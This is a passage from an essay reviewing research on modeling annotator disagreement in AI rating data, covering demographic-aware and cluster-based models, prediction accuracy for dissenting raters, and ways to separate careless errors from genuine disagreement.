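Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared jury learning with a model of their own that sends each prediction to specialised subnetworks, partly according to the rater's demographics. Their model had the lowest error for every demographic group on a toxicity dataset with more than 17,000 raters. On DICES-350, however, it lost to a fine-tuned Llama model that received the text and a written description of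 the rater. The researchers put this down to the weak link between demographics and ratings in DICES. (They used all 123 raters, including the 19 with poor-quality work, which may have weakened the link further.)

Grouping people by how they rate may work better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and trains models to predict each cluster's label. Models that predicted all the clusters' labels together did better than a majority-vote model. Clustering also avoids assuming that people of the same race or age think alike, though it might group careless raters as if they shared a point of view.

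*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets, and found that predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. Having fewer ratings from someone did not significantly worsen the predictions for that person, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not help much. Some of the hard-to-predict annotators were presumably careless, and no model could predict random answers. But dissenters are the people such a model is most needed to represent, and a laboratory that used it to stand in for a minority would be relying on its least accurate predictions.

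*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) models groups instead of individuals. Its system takes a text, the rater's group and the group the text is about, and predicts whether the rater's group would call the text toxic. Eight rater groups and eight target groups make 64 combinations, many with hardly any data, so a separate component for each combination would be impractical. The system instead learns one component for each rater group and one for each target group, 16 in all, and adds their outputs.

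Whoever uses the system then sets how much each group's prediction counts. For a remark about Black women, they could give most of the weight to Black women's predicted judgment. Users still have to decide whose view should count, but their choice is explicit and easy to change, whereas a majority vote builds it into the labels. The method also requires only the raters' group membership, which is less intrusive than a record of each person's answers. However, it predicts only one view per group, even though members of the same group often disagree.

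### Keeping the errors too

The main objection to keeping every rating is that this also keeps mistaken ones. One of the badger letter's 5s might come from a rater who judged the attacker's opening message, and a model trained on all five ratings would learn from that error as readily as from a considered judgment. Xu, Derricks and colleagues concede that their approach assumes disagreement is meaningful when it may be only noise.

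One reply is that laboratories can remove careless raters without removing people for their opinions. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they recruited for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers. None of these tests depends on agreement with other raters. Majority voting and reliability weighting, by contrast, treat disagreement with other raters as a sign of error. They also miss mistakes that most raters make, such as a shared misreading of the question.

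A second reply is that much of the disagreement doesn't look like carelessness. In the dataset that Muhumuza and colleagues used, annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. The researchers compared the highlights of pairs who had disagreed about whether a post was "hateful" or "offensive". In 58.2% of these pairs, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. The average overlap was about the same as for pairs who had chosen the same label. The annotators seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they made the post hateful or offensive. They may still have been unsure what "hateful" meant, so this is better evidence against carelessness than for a difference in values.

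Random errors also do limited damage when there are many ratings, because they rarely change which reply scores higher. But with rare harms, a few mistakes can outnumber the real objections. Xu, Derricks and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators agree with themselves, which would take little work if a laboratory did it only for disputed items. It could show the badger letter again to the two people who gave it a 5. If one of them now gives it a 1 and can't explain the earlier rating, the laboratory can drop that 5 and keep the other.
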